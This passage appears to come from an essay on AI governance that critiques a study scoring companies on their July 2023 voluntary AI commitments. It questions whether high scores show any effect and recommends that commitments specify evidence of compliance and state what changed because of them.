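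A high score doesn't show that the commitments had an effect either. OpenAI was already testing its models with outside experts before July 2023, and it would have earned points for continuing. The study has no comparison group of similar companies that didn't sign, and it doesn't score the signatories' conduct before they signed. King and Lenox had both kinds of information when they studied the chemical industry.

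Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company kept them, and that companies publish a report within, for example, six months. They also want companies to say whether the commitment led them to do anything they wouldn't have done otherwise. Developers could do the same for their frameworks. For each threshold a model reached, a company could publish what its staff had already planned to do and what they changed because of the threshold. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 when it separated the monitoring it required for all its strongest models from the extra monitoring it required for Astra.
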